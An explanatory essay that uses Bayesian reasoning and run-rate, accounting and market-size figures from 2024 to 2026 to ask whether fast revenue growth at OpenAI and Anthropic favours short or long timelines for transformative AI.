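# Why fast AI revenue growth is compatible with both short and long timelines

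## What would it mean for revenue growth to be evidence about AI timelines?

Since 2023, revenue at the companies that build the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems has grown several-fold each year. According to *An update on AI's most important number* (Josh You and Lynette Bye, 2026), a newsletter of the research group Epoch AI, the combined annual revenue rate of the two largest, OpenAI and Anthropic, rose from about $2 billion at the start of 2024 to about $105 billion in August 2026. People who forecast when AI will transform the economy now disagree about what this growth is evidence of. Two people can accept the same revenue figures, and one can conclude that machines will do most human work within a few years while the other concludes that some companies have a useful product and are selling a lot of it.

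A milder version of the dispute took place in May 2026. Schubert (2026), in *The tables have turned on AI sceptics*, argued that any plausible extension of the revenue trend has AI accounting for much of the economy within ten years, and that this is arguably more direct evidence than any other forecasting method supplies. Schubert added that very long timelines require growth to slow dramatically, and that the burden of proof is on those who expect that slowdown. Yarrow Bouchard replied in a comment that the growth so far fits several explanations, including an investment bubble and narrow AI applications that make money without leading to anything more general. Josh You, in another comment, considered the growth "strongly suggestive" of imminent transformation but not proof of it.

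Bouchard is right that fast revenue growth is compatible with both short and long timelines. But an observation can be compatible with two explanations and still be evidence for one of them, if it is, say, ten times as probable under that one. Schubert's argument also has a gap. If fast-growing businesses nearly always slow down, then requiring a slowdown makes a forecast only slightly less probable. To make progress, both sides need to say what they expected revenue to do and how confident they were.

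### Terms and hypotheses

A timeline is a forecast of when transformative AI will arrive. Careful forecasters give it as a probability distribution over years. Here, transformative AI means AI that can do most of the work people now do, with economic effects on the scale of the industrial revolution.

Definitions of transformative AI vary. Holden Karnofsky, writing in 2016 for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, defined it as AI that brings about a transition at least comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone (2019), in *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence*, objected that it is far from obvious what a change of that size would consist of. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026) uses a stricter definition, which requires unaided machines to perform every economically valuable task better than people.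 A definition based on "most work" is weaker than one that requires "every task", and easier to check than a comparison with the industrial revolution. Many forecasters instead use the term artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning roughly AI that matches people across the whole range of intellectual work. In some scenarios AI could meet one definition but not the other, but arguments about revenue tend to use the two terms interchangeably.

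The scale of change in the definition is easy to underestimate. Muehlhauser wrote *What Open Philanthropy Means by "Transformative AI"* because most readers new to the term were misunderstanding it. He charted six measures of human empowerment and well-being across recorded history. They changed much more after the first industrial revolution than they did with the Black Death, the two world wars, or the so-called second and third industrial revolutions. A technology could therefore create some of the largest companies in the world and still fall far short of being transformative.

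Diffusion is the spread of an existing technology through firms and households, as distinct from improvement of the technology itself. In *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) distinguish the invention of new AI methods (such as large language models), the development of products that use them, and the adoption of those products. They argue that these steps run at different speeds and that transformative effects will take decades. They also count electricity and the internet as "normal" technologies, so AI could be normal in their sense and still matter a great deal. Revenue reflects both improvement and diffusion, since it rises when a company releases a better model and when more firms buy an existing one.

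The dispute over revenue becomes easier to handle with three hypotheses:

- The short-timeline view: transformative AI arrives within about five years.
- The long-timeline view: transformative AI takes fifteen years or more, and in the meantime AI of roughly the present kind spreads and earns money. Narayanan and Kapoor's position, the normal-technology view, is one form of this.
- The plateau view: AI sales level off soon, because the products are worth much less than buyers now pay for them.

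The short-timeline and long-timeline views simplify a continuum. In *What the hell happened with AI timelines in 2026?*, a podcast episode recorded in July 2026, Wiblin describes a range of opinion inside the AI industry that runs from 2028 to 15, 20 or 25 years away. He sees a very real chance of a slower path that lasts until the mid-2030s, which falls between the two views. Most people spread their probability over all of these dates. The extremes are still the useful place to start, because their predictions about revenue should differ the most. If revenue growth can't help us distinguish a five-year timeline from a twenty-year one, it is unlikely to help us distinguish eight years from twelve.

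### Evidence as comparison

An observation favours one hypothesis over a rival to the extent that it was more probable if the hypothesis is true than if the rival is true. The ratio of those two probabilities is the likelihood ratio. Bayes' rule, in its odds form, tells a reasoner what to do with it:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The prior odds are the probability of one hypothesis divided by the probability of the other before the observation, and the posterior odds are the same quotient afterwards. The philosopher Elliott Sober, in *The probabilistic turn* (2015), derives the rule from the ordinary form of Bayes' theorem, in which the probability of a hypothesis H given evidence E is

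P(H | E) = P(E | H) × P(H) / P(E)

If we write Bayes' theorem for two hypotheses and divide one equation by the other, the overall probability of the evidence, P(E), cancels. We can therefore compare two hypotheses about the future of AI without listing every other possibility. It also follows that an observation can change the odds between two hypotheses only if its probability differs under them.

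Sober illustrates the rule with a medical test. Susan starts with a one in a thousand chance of having tuberculosis. The test comes out positive for 96 percent of people who have the disease and 2 percent of people who do not. Her prior odds are 1 to 999 and the likelihood ratio is 0.96 / 0.02 = 48, so a positive result raises her odds to 48 to 999, a probability of just under 5 percent. The result is strong evidence, but she still probably does not have the disease. A second positive result would multiply the odds by 48 again, to 2,304 to 999, a probability of about 70 percent. The second multiplication is legitimate only because the two results are independent given whether she has the disease. Successive quarters of AI revenue are not independent in this way, since many of the customers who pay in one quarter also paid in the quarter before.

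The laboratory might also report that Susan has a blood group shared by only one person in a thousand, which would be surprising. But if people with tuberculosis have that blood group exactly as often as everyone else, the likelihood ratio is 0.001 / 0.001 = 1, and her odds of being ill stay the same. A negative test result would have surprised nobody, because 98 percent of healthy people test negative and nearly everyone is healthy. Yet only 4 percent of people with the disease test negative, so the ratio would have been 0.04 / 0.98, and the odds that Susan is ill would have dropped from 1 in 999 to about 1 in 24,500. Surprise depends on how improbable an observation was overall, so it doesn't determine how well the observation discriminates between two hypotheses, which depends on how different its probability is under each.

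You and Bye call the 2026 acceleration in AI revenue growth "simply astonishing", because a technology firm with more than $1 billion in revenue very rarely grows by more than 100 percent a year. This comparison is strong evidence against the idea that AI sells like ordinary business software, but by itself it does not favor short or long timelines. You and Bye offer two readings. The acceleration may be a temporary spurt that began when coding agents (programs that carry out software tasks with little supervision) became good enough late in 2025. Or AI may be on a path to automate the whole economy, in which case the usual slowdown will not come. Suppose a forecaster with short timelines and a forecaster with long ones had each given the growth of 2026 one chance in fifty. Both should be astonished, but the growth would not be evidence for either forecaster's timeline over the other's.

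Wiblin also notes that how much people update depends on what they had predicted. He lists revenue growth among five developments of 2026 that moved him towards earlier dates, because revenue grew faster than he or almost anyone had anticipated. His stated reason shows that the growth was surprising. To favour a short timeline, the growth must also have been less likely if transformative AI is far off than if it is near, and that needs a separate argument. Wiblin puts the net change in his timeline at about one year, after counting all five developments and one that pointed the other way.

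The comparison also goes wrong if people work out what a hypothesis predicted only after they have seen the result. Any particular sequence of ten fair coin tosses has a probability of 1 in 1,024. Someone who has seen the sequence can propose that the coin was fixed to produce exactly that result, which would make it certain, and claim a likelihood ratio of 1,024 in favour of this hypothesis. The statistician George Barnard noted in 1972, in a passage that *BREAKING THE LAW! (of likelihood)* (2014) reproduces, that there is always a rival hypothesis that "things just had to turn out the way they actually did". In the odds form, the prior corrects for this. There are 1,024 such hypotheses, one for each possible sequence, and before the tosses nobody had a reason to prefer this one, so its share of the prior probability is small enough to cancel the ratio.

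People on either side can fit revenue figures to their view after the fact. Someone who believes in slow diffusion can say in 2026 that they always expected explosive early sales, and someone who believes in short timelines could have explained flat revenue by saying that the companies were keeping their best systems for internal research. Predictions written down beforehand are better evidence. For example, a late-2025 essay from the venture-capital firm Sequoia Capital predicted that AGI would arrive in the 2030s at the earliest, but that AI adoption would not be delayed and some start-ups would go from nothing to $1 billion in revenue. Venture investors have an interest in making such predictions, but the essay shows that at least one observer expected both later AGI and very fast sales growth before most of the growth of 2026 had happened.

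### Three questions about the same chart

People arguing about AI revenue often conflate three questions: whether AI is valuable, whether it will become a very large industry, and whether transformative AI is near.

Revenue is close to direct evidence that AI is valuable to its users. Wiblin remarks that it is hard to get people to spend tens of billions of dollars on something they find useless, and he regards the claim that AI is useless as no longer tenable. He also reports that Anthropic's gross margin on running its models rose from 38 percent to over 70 percent in the year to May 2026, which is evidence against the suspicion that customers buy only because the companies sell at a loss, though people dispute which costs belong in that figure. Schubert adds that the charge of hype is stronger against share prices and investment than against spending by people who use the product every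 day. Defenders of the plateau view can still hold it, but they have to argue that buyers are overestimating what they get or are paying for trials that they will not renew.

Revenue also bears on the eventual size of the industry, because diffusion takes time and many potential customers have barely started using AI. You and Bye imagine that revenue and capabilities grow briskly for one more year, taking the combined revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic past $300 billion a year, and that capabilities then freeze in August 2027. They expect AI to become a trillion-dollar industry anyway. In that scenario, AI is an enormous business success, but transformative AI does not arrive, at least while capabilities stay frozen. They estimate that today's generative AI market, at close to $200 billion a year, is around one-thousandth of the world economy. By the same reckoning, a trillion-dollar industry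 would be about half of one percent, which is huge but well within what Narayanan and Kapoor would call normal.

Revenue only indirectly reflects the factors that determine whether transformative AI is near. Wiblin names four uncertainties that, in his view, divide people who expect superintelligence in 2028 from people who expect it decades later: how many of a human researcher's skills an AI needs before it can improve itself without help; whether current training methods are missing something essential, such as original insight; whether training on tasks with checkable answers, like coding, carries over to messier work; and whether a shortage of computing power would hold research back even after AI had automated it. A software firm that pays for a coding agent in 2026 has learned that the agent is worth the price, which is compatible with almost any answer to these questions. Bouchard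 says the answer to whether revenue will keep climbing or level out "is not in the chart".

Revenue growth can nonetheless make a short timeline more probable without favouring it over a long one. Suppose someone starts with 20 percent on the short-timeline view, 50 percent on the long-timeline view and 30 percent on the plateau view (the figures are invented). Suppose also that continued growth rules out the plateau view and is equally probable under the other two. The 30 percent is then divided between those two in proportion to their starting probabilities. The short-timeline view rises to about 29 percent and the long-timeline view to about 71 percent, while the odds between them remain 2 to 5. It would therefore be correct to say both that revenue growth has made transformative AI within five years more likely and that it has not favoured short timelines over long ones.

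## How fast has AI revenue grown, and how reliable are the figures?

Most arguments about AI revenue start from the run rates of OpenAI and Anthropic. A run rate is the revenue of a recent short period scaled up to a full year. The first four rows of the table are You and Bye's totals for the two companies. The last row adds two later run rates, almost $50 billion for OpenAI in September 2026 (Reuters, *OpenAI's September annualized revenue nears $50 billion, less than previously indicated*) and about $71 billion for Anthropic on 30 September. Ehsan (2026), in *Anthropic Says Its Revenue Run Rate Jumped to an $81 Billion Run*, calculated the second figure from Anthropic's S-1, the document a company files with US regulators before it sells shares to the public.

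| Date | Combined run rate | Growth since the previous January, as an annual multiple |
|---|---|---|
| Start of 2024 | $2.1 billion | – |
| Start of 2025 | $6.5 billion | 3.1x |
| Start of 2026 | $30 billion | 4.7x |
| August 2026 | $105 billion | 7.5x |
| End of September 2026 | about $121 billion | 6.4x |

The two multiples for 2026 are projections. The combined run rate grew 3.5-fold between January and August, and at that pace it would grow 7.5-fold over twelve months. You and Bye point out that growth may already have been slowing within the year. The total nearly doubled in the first quarter, to about $55 billion, and then took around four months to double again. They add that the underlying dates and amounts are too uncertain to take such calculations literally.

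Anthropic's run rate reached about $81 billion on 31 October, and Reuters' sources expect it to reach $100 billion by the end of the year. *OpenAI revenue gap came from ‘OpenAI’s own investors’* (Dina, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that OpenAI expects its own to reach $70 billion by then. If both forecasts are right, the companies' combined run rate will have multiplied by about 5.7 in 2026, compared with 4.7 in 2025.

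### Run rate and recognised revenue

Recognised revenue is what a company books for a past period under accounting rules, and it is much lower than the run rate when the company is growing fast. Anthropic put its run rate at about $9 billion at the end of 2025, in an announcement that the software developer Willison (2026) quotes. Mills (2026) reported in *Scoop* that Anthropic's recognised revenue for the whole of 2025 was nearly $4.6 billion. Both figures are correct, because the company earned much less in the early months of the year than in December, and the run rate leaves those months out. Comparisons of one company's run rate with another's annual revenue can therefore be wrong by a factor of two.

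Anthropic calculates its run rate by multiplying the usage fees from the last 28 days by 13, which covers 364 days, and adding one month of subscription fees multiplied by 12. Suppose that usage fees over 28 days come to $5 billion and monthly subscriptions to $500 million (the figures are invented). The run rate is 13 × $5 billion + 12 × $0.5 billion = $71 billion. If a few large customers then run a one-off project that adds $500 million of usage fees to the 28-day total, the run rate rises by $6.5 billion, to $77.5 billion, although the company has taken in only $500 million more and that extra revenue may not recur.

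This makes short-term changes in the run rate a poor guide to the trend. Anthropic's run rate topped $65 billion at the end of July and was $71 billion on 30 September, a rise of about 9 percent in two months. At that pace, revenue would multiply by 1.7 over a year. In October the run rate rose by 14 percent, a pace that would multiply revenue almost by five over a year. The company's prospects are unlikely to have changed that much in four weeks. Anthropic cautions in the filing that the run rate is not a forecast, that nobody has independently verified it, that holidays can move it, and that it can include fees from customers whom the company later finds to have broken its usage policies. It also warns that growth in the run rate will slow, possibly sharply.

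Recognised revenue has so far roughly matched the reported run rates. Anthropic said in May 2026 that its run rate had passed $47 billion. It later reported revenue of $11.56 billion for the second quarter, which has its midpoint in mid-May, or $46.2 billion at an annual rate. The two companies' combined third-quarter revenue was about $27 billion, or $108 billion at an annual rate. You and Bye's total for August, the middle month of that quarter, was $105 billion. That total relied partly on leaks and press reports, but it was within about 3 percent of the annualised figure from the later accounts.

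The evidence is still better for Anthropic than for OpenAI. Anthropic began trading on the Nasdaq in November 2026 (Revell, 2026, *Anthropic begins trading on Nasdaq in record-breaking IPO*), so it now faces legal penalties for false statements in its accounts. OpenAI remains private and has put off a listing until 2027. The public learns its numbers from its executives and from unnamed people who have heard them on investor calls.

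### The slowdown at Anthropic

Anthropic's recognised revenue in the first quarter of 2026 was $4.73 billion, according to documents that Fortune (2026) described. It rose to $11.56 billion in the second quarter and $16.96 billion in the third. Quarter-on-quarter growth fell from about 144 percent to 47 percent. The dollar increase also shrank, from $6.8 billion to $5.4 billion.

Growth of 47 percent a quarter is still very high, and would multiply revenue by about 4.6 if it lasted a year. It is also close to Anthropic's pace before the surge of early 2026. Anthropic's revenue for the first nine months of 2026 was 1,206 percent higher than a year earlier, according to 杨 (2026), in *OpenAI第三季度营收预计增长50%，达到100亿美元*, a Chinese-language summary of a Wall Street Journal report. That implies about $2.5 billion for the first nine months of 2025, which leaves roughly $2 billion for the last quarter.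 Revenue in the third quarter was $1.38 billion, so it grew by between 45 and 50 percent in the fourth. It then more than doubled in each of the next two quarters before growth returned to about its earlier rate.

Anthropic's third-quarter revenue was still 12 times what it had been a year earlier. This annual multiple will include the two exceptional quarters until early 2027, so a slowdown will take some time to show up in it. The fall from 144 to 47 percent is also incomplete on its own, because the starting point was abnormal.

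### How the two companies book sales through cloud platforms

Many customers buy AI models through a cloud provider such as Amazon or Google, which keeps part of the price. In *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported*, Mills (2026) gives the example of a customer who pays $100 through a cloud provider. Anthropic can record the full $100 as revenue and list the provider's cut as an expense, which is called gross booking. OpenAI records only its own share of certain partner sales, which is called net booking. Both methods comply with US accounting rules. The choice depends on how each company sees its role in the sale, including who controls the customer relationship and who is responsible for delivering the product.

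This difference produced a large error in the public record. In late September 2026, Axios and other outlets reported that OpenAI's run rate was close to $70 billion. Nine days later Mills corrected the figure to $50 billion. OpenAI had shown investors a number that it had "grossed up" to make it comparable with Anthropic's, and the press had taken it for the company's ordinary run rate. (The $70 billion that OpenAI expects by the end of the year is a separate figure.)

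Reuters calculated that Anthropic pays its cloud partners about 16 percent of what it earns through them, and that these sales made up half of its revenue in 2025. If the same proportions hold in 2026, subtracting these payments would lower Anthropic's reported revenue by about 8 percent. The combined run rate at the end of September would then be about $115 billion with both companies on a net basis, compared with the $121 billion in the table, which mixes net and gross figures. With both on a gross basis, it would be about $141 billion.

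OpenAI's $20 billion adjustment is surprisingly large. If its partners also kept 16 percent, their cut on $70 billion of sales would be at most about $11 billion. Either OpenAI's partners keep a much bigger share or the grossed-up figure included something else, so the $141 billion total is less certain than the other two.

The accounting differences do not cast doubt on the main trend, because they can change the combined run rate by perhaps a fifth, while it has risen about fifty-fold since the start of 2024. They also have little effect on the growth rate of a single company that keeps to one method, since a constant markup cancels when one year's revenue is divided by another's. But they are large enough to distort comparisons of the two companies' size, and they could distort growth rates if the share of sales made through cloud platforms changes. That may well happen, since OpenAI's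 finance chief, Sarah Friar, expects distribution deals with more cloud providers to give the company a strong push in 2027.

### Why the combined figure is better evidence

Some of OpenAI's or Anthropic's growth can come at the other's expense. When a firm cancels its OpenAI contract and spends the same money with Anthropic, Anthropic grows but the demand for AI does not, so neither company alone represents the market. You and Bye add the two companies' revenue together for this reason, since Anthropic's most striking growth came while it was catching up with and overtaking OpenAI. Anthropic's run rate grew ninefold in the first ten months of 2026, while OpenAI's went from $20 billion to $50 billion in nine months.

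Growth at a single company can be a poor guide to growth across the industry. In the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic's quarterly revenue growth fell by two-thirds, to 47 percent, while OpenAI's rose from 18 percent to nearly 50 percent, bringing its quarterly revenue to $10 billion. The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026) attributes OpenAI's recovery to competitive new models, aggressive price cuts and a greater focus on agents.

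Growth slowed less sharply for OpenAI and Anthropic combined than for Anthropic alone. OpenAI's revenue was roughly $5.7 billion in the first quarter, according to The Information (as cited by the newsletter Augment Pulse), and $6.7 billion in the second. With Anthropic's revenue included, the totals for the three quarters were about $10.4 billion, $18.3 billion and $27 billion, so quarterly growth slowed from 75 percent to 48 percent. In dollars, the two companies together added slightly more in the third quarter than in the second ($8.7 billion against $7.8 billion), even though Anthropic added less. At 48 percent a quarter, revenue would multiply by about 4.8 in a year, almost exactly the pace of 2025.

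These totals do not prove that customers moved from Anthropic to OpenAI. New customers might have chosen OpenAI while existing Anthropic customers increased their spending more slowly. The combined figure is useful because it is the same in either case. But it is still affected by shifts between these two companies and others, such as Google or the developers of models that anyone can download. Removing the effect of those shifts requires figures for the whole market.

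### The wider market

The research newsletter Exponential View has tried to estimate all spending on generative AI outside China. Its founder, Azeem Azhar, described the results in an interview that excessreturnspod published as *Full Transcript*. Exponential View estimates that customers spent about $110 billion in the twelve months to June 2026, and that June's spending was equivalent to $175 billion a year. The combined run rate of OpenAI and Anthropic was $55 billion in late March and $105 billion in August, so in June they accounted for somewhere between about a third and three-fifths of that month's spending.

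The main difficulty in such an estimate is avoiding double counting. If a company pays Anthropic $10 and Anthropic passes part of it on to Google or Amazon for computing, adding up every seller's revenue counts that part twice. Azhar's team assessed about a thousand companies, modeled the finances of the largest to estimate how much each passes on to its suppliers, and checked the result against the number of chips and the amount of electrical power in use. He stresses that this is not an audit. The $175 billion total also includes what AI companies spend on cloud capacity to train their models. That money can come from investors as well as customers, so the total is not purely a measure of what users will pay for AI.

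Azhar says revenue was growing about as fast in the summer of 2026 as in December 2025, though his team had expected growth to slow. He says total revenue also exceeded the team's September 2025 forecast, largely because Anthropic did so well. This is some evidence that the two leading companies did not grow mainly by taking sales from smaller ones.

This market is around one-thousandth the size of the world economy, according to You and Bye, but the comparison gives only a sense of scale. Economic output measures the value each firm adds, whereas an AI company's revenue includes money it passes on to suppliers. Neither number includes benefits that users don't pay for.

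## Why do people with short timelines point to revenue?

People with short timelines point to revenue mainly because fast growth, if it continued, would soon make AI sales as large as today's world economy. If sales started at about one-thousandth of that size and grew tenfold a year, they would reach it in three years. Some also see revenue as a cause of progress, since it helps pay for the computing power (compute) that AI companies use to build better models.

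### The extrapolation argument

A version that forecasters debated online in early 2026 has two premises:

1. Anthropic's revenue has grown about tenfold a year for three years, and it may keep growing at that rate.
2. When AGI arrives, the leading AI company will have revenue of between $100 billion and $10 trillion a year.

Anthropic's run rate was a little under $10 billion at the end of 2025. Tenfold growth would take it to about $100 billion at the end of 2026, $1 trillion at the end of 2027 and $10 trillion at the end of 2028. If both premises hold, AGI arrives between the end of 2026 and the end of 2028. In general, the number of years T that revenue needs to grow from R₀ to R at a constant annual multiple g is

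T = log(R / R₀) / log(g)

In this version, AGI means that AI research would slow down more if the AI systems disappeared than if the human researchers did. AI companies could reach that point well before AI can do most of the work in the wider economy.

The second premise makes the argument attractive. Forecasting AGI by extending a trend requires a threshold, and nobody knows which benchmark score or how much compute corresponds to AGI. Revenue at least has a natural scale, which is the world economy's output of about $111 trillion a year. It is hard to see how AI could earn a large share of that without doing a large share of the work.

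The two limits in the premise are still rough. The lower one assumes that AGI was unlikely to arrive in 2026, so it is partly a guess about timelines. Walmart takes in about $700 billion a year, so revenue of $100 billion is clearly not a sign of transformation in itself. The upper limit assumes that if one company earned $10 trillion, the whole AI industry would earn 50 to 100 percent of current world output. You and Bye's figures put the generative AI market at about three times Anthropic's revenue. At that ratio, the industry would earn closer to 30 percent. That would be an economic upheaval, but AI might still be unable to do many human jobs.

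Revenue has roughly followed the projection so far, since Anthropic's run rate may reach $100 billion by the end of 2026. But at the company's slower third-quarter pace of about 4.6x a year, the run rate would reach $10 trillion around the end of 2029, a year later than originally projected.

### Other versions of the calculation

The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group that wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, includes a similar calculation in its *AI Futures Model* (2025) for the combined revenue of the leading AI companies. Revenue starts at about $20 billion in December 2025 and grows by a factor of 4.1 each year. To reach $100 trillion, it has to grow 5,000-fold, which takes log(5,000) / log(4.1) ≈ 6 years, until around the end of 2031.

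Another calculation, from 2025, uses a nearer target, the point at which AI accounts for 20 percent of US output, or about $6 trillion a year. It assumes that half of the AI companies' $20 billion in revenue came from the United States, and that each dollar of revenue corresponds to ten dollars of output because the companies capture only part of the value they create. US revenue would then have to rise from $10 billion to $600 billion. At 3x a year, that would take a little under four years and reach the target in 2029. If each dollar of revenue corresponds to only three to five dollars of output, the date is up to about a year later.

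Nobody has measured this multiplier well. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) estimates that generative AI gave US consumers a surplus (value beyond what they pay) of $172 billion a year by early 2026. That is almost six times the combined run rate of OpenAI and Anthropic at the start of the year, so users seem to get much more than they pay for. But the estimate doesn't confirm the tenfold assumption, because most of the tools are free or nearly free and official measures of output largely leave out consumer surplus.

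You and Bye use rounder numbers. At 3x a year, revenue grows about tenfold every two years, so it would grow from $100 billion to $100 trillion, roughly the size of the current world economy, in six years. They conclude that within those six years, either growth will slow or AI will dramatically reshape the economy.

These versions give different dates mostly because they assume different growth rates and targets. The table below starts from the combined run rate of OpenAI and Anthropic at the end of September 2026, about $121 billion, and shows the year revenue would pass each level if the growth rate stayed constant.

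| Annual growth multiple | $1 trillion | $10 trillion | $100 trillion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10x | 2027 | 2028 | 2029 |
| 4.1x | 2028 | 2029 | 2031 |
| 3x | 2028 | 2030 | 2032 |
| 2x | 2029 | 2033 | 2036 |
| 1.5x | 2031 | 2037 | 2043 |

The projection depends much less on the current size of AI revenue than on how long fast growth lasts, which an extrapolation has to assume. If the two companies were earning twice as much today, they would reach $100 trillion only six months sooner with revenue growing 4.1x a year. If growth fell from 4.1x to 2x a year, they would reach it five years later.

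### How much weight forecasters give it

Most people who make these calculations only partly trust them. The tenfold version came from someone who considered its first premise dubious and expected growth to slow at some point, without knowing when. You and Bye describe their own six-year figure as "not really a reasonable forecast" and offer it to show how fast current growth is. The US calculation came from someone who also expected growth to slow, but who gave about a 35 percent chance, substantial for such an extreme outcome, that it would stay at least exponential until AI reached 20 percent of US output before 2030.

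The AI Futures Project gives revenue some weight, but prefers to extrapolate what AI systems can do. The group notes that every earlier fast-growing technology sector eventually levelled off, though it thinks AI could be an exception because AI can in principle do everything. It adds that revenue trends change all the time, so forecasters need to understand what drives them, and that it is unclear what level of revenue would correspond to AGI. The project's Daniel Kokotajlo thinks AI revenue making up most of the world economy is a decent proxy for AGI, but he trusts revenue extrapolation less than the group's main model.

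In August 2026, the AI Futures Project tried to deal with the second of these problems by tying revenue to capability instead of to the calendar. It measured capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into one score. The leading company's revenue had grown tenfold for every 15 points of ECI, so

future revenue = current revenue × 10^(ECI gain / 15)

Revenue grows tenfold if the best models gain 15 points in a year, and by a factor of about 4.6 if they gain 10. A forecaster can use this to work out how revenue would change if, for example, companies built data centres more slowly or AI sped up its own development. The group used the relationship to forecast an "automated coder", an AI so useful that the leading company would sooner dismiss its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. It guessed what the company's revenue would be when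 it had such an AI, then worked back to the capability required.

The authors still adjusted the result by hand. They expected growth to slow soon and took 5x to 7x a year as their median for the current rate, although Anthropic had been growing tenfold. This was partly because revenue also depends on profit margins and on how much compute a company uses to serve customers, which the formula leaves out. As one reader of the AI Futures Project put it, a company can sell more without getting much closer to AI that works without human coders.

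The group gives more weight to coding uplift, meaning how much AI speeds up the work of software engineers at AI companies. It finds it easier to say how much uplift an automated coder would provide than how much revenue would come with it. In one of the group's forecasts, coding uplift gets about half of the weight, and revenue and a measure based on the length of coding tasks that AI can complete make up the rest.

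Kokotajlo is somewhat more confident because all three methods gave similar dates for the automated coder. This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because all three rely on the same forecast of how fast AI inputs and research will grow. The authors acknowledge that they may have unconsciously chosen parameters that confirmed their existing views.

In December 2025, Kokotajlo wrote that AI revenue growth of 4x or more in 2026 would be evidence for shorter timelines, and growth of 2x or less would be evidence for longer ones. The combined run rate of OpenAI and Anthropic had quadrupled by the end of September 2026, which favours shorter timelines by his standard. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) had already cited Anthropic's tenfold growth as one reason for earlier dates. But Kokotajlo's test doesn't specify how large the update should be.

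### Does the argument assume its conclusion?

Critics of the tenfold version object that it is circular. Suppose that no company can earn $10 trillion in 2028 without AGI. Then every future in which Anthropic earns that much is also a future with AGI, so

P($10 trillion by 2028) ≤ P(AGI by 2028)

If $10 trillion in AI revenue by 2028 would require AGI, a sceptic who gives AGI by then a probability of 2 percent must give that revenue at most 2 percent. An argument that starts from revenue being on course for $10 trillion therefore relies on a premise the sceptic considers at least as improbable as the conclusion. Most sceptics already believe that the trend will break if we do not get AGI, which is logically equivalent to saying that we will have AGI if the trend continues. One critic compared the argument to extrapolating the growth of a puppy that has doubled in size within a few weeks.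 Nobody concludes that the puppy must be a mutant, even though on that trend it will soon be bigger than any dog that has ever lived.

Defenders reply that we know roughly how large dogs get, whereas AI's growth has no obvious limit. People do all the work in today's economy, and AI could in principle do everything that people do. They add that Anthropic's observed growth measures how quickly AI is becoming more useful. On this reading, the extrapolation is a claim about the speed of improvement. Forecasters can then conclude, without using the word "AGI", that AI will take over large parts of the economy within a few years if that speed holds.

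The reply answers the puppy comparison but only part of the charge of circularity. Past growth is evidence that a sceptic should take into account. But a technology with no upper limit can still grow slowly, and AI that will eventually do all human work might take three more years to get there or fifty. How much past growth should change the sceptic's view depends on its likelihood ratio, which the extrapolation does not provide.

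The argument is more useful as a check on whether someone's beliefs fit together. The probability of AGI by 2028 must be at least

P(trend holds until 2028) × P(AGI by 2028, if the trend holds)

Suppose someone thinks there is a 10 percent chance that Anthropic keeps growing tenfold a year until the end of 2028, and an 80 percent chance of AGI by then if it does. They must then put the chance of AGI by the end of 2028 at 8 percent or more. If they had previously said 1 percent, they need to change at least one of the three numbers, and they may well decide that 10 percent was too high. Still, some people find it easier to judge how fast a company might grow than how soon a machine might replace researchers, and thinking about revenue can show them that they were overconfident about timelines. This is a reason to take short timelines seriously, but it doesn't show that the trend will hold.

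The claim that $10 trillion requires AGI is also open to dispute. An AI that was outstanding at engineering, medicine and law but poor at much else might earn that much after spreading through the economy for a decade, because the world already spends enormous sums on those services. Some defenders of the argument accept this and apply it only to revenue reached within the next few years. If a company reached $10 trillion by 2029, customers would have had little time to build products around a limited AI and reorganise their work, so the AI would probably have to be able to replace professionals directly.

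### Who has the burden of proof?

Most of the calculations above come from people who doubt that growth will continue. Schubert makes the more ambitious claim that the burden of proof lies with those who expect a dramatic slowdown. He is addressing sceptics who want forecasts to rest on clear empirical trends rather than speculation, a stance he calls epistemic conservatism. He argues that they used to have good reason to dismiss short timelines, because forecasters relied on intuition or on debatable comparisons. His example is Ajeya Cotra's 2020 report *Bio Anchors*, which compared the compute used to train AI with estimates of the compute used by the human brain. Its median date was around 2052, but its forecasts varied by several decades depending on the assumptions. Revenue requires much less theory, since it measures what people pay for AI.

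Schubert is right that long timelines require a large slowdown in revenue growth. Suppose that AI revenue of $10 trillion a year would be a sign that the economy was being transformed. For the combined run rate of OpenAI and Anthropic to stay below that level until the end of 2041, it would have to grow by less than about 34 percent a year on average, compared with the several-fold growth of recent years. That would be a dramatic change from AI's growth since 2023, but slowdowns of this size are quite ordinary for successful companies, and 34 percent is still slightly faster than the 20 to 30 percent that You and Bye give for mature technology giants.

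A conservative forecaster could also extend the trend in world output, which has grown by roughly 3 to 4 percent a year in recent decades. If that continues while AI revenue grows by 4.1x a year, AI revenue in 2031 will equal about three-quarters of world output. That is hardly possible without a radical change in how the economy works, so one of the two trends almost certainly has to break. The trend in world output is much older, and a preference for extending trends is no reason to drop it for one that has lasted three years.

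The AI Futures Project suggests, as a rule of thumb, that its benchmark trends will continue for about as long as they have lasted so far. Applied to revenue, this would mean about three more years of fast growth. At 4.1x a year, the combined run rate would reach about $8 trillion in the autumn of 2029, which is high enough to make short timelines look plausible. But the rule doesn't depend on how large revenue already is, and quadrupling revenue from $2 trillion is a very different task from quadrupling it from $2 billion.

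Expert opinion is also a problem for Schubert's claim, since a conservative forecaster would normally give it weight. In a survey by the Forecasting Research Institute, economists projected economic growth of 3.5 percent a year by 2050, even assuming that AI would outperform the best people in research, coding and leadership by 2030. Schubert doubts that they have thought much about the effects of AI, and he may be right, but setting aside expert forecasts to extend a three-year trend also needs defending. It seems fairer to ask both sides for an explanation. People who expect a slowdown should explain what will cause it and roughly when, and people who expect growth to continue should explain what will sustain it at sizes no company has ever reached.

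### Revenue as a cause of progress

One possible explanation for continued growth is that revenue helps produce the next improvement in AI. Better models bring in more revenue, which pays for more compute directly and attracts investment that pays for even more. Companies then use the compute to run more experiments and train better models. You and Bye call this the compute feedback loop. Stanford HAI reports that revenue and spending on computing infrastructure were both reaching record levels in 2026. We would expect this if the loop were operating, but also if investors were simply spending in anticipation of future sales.

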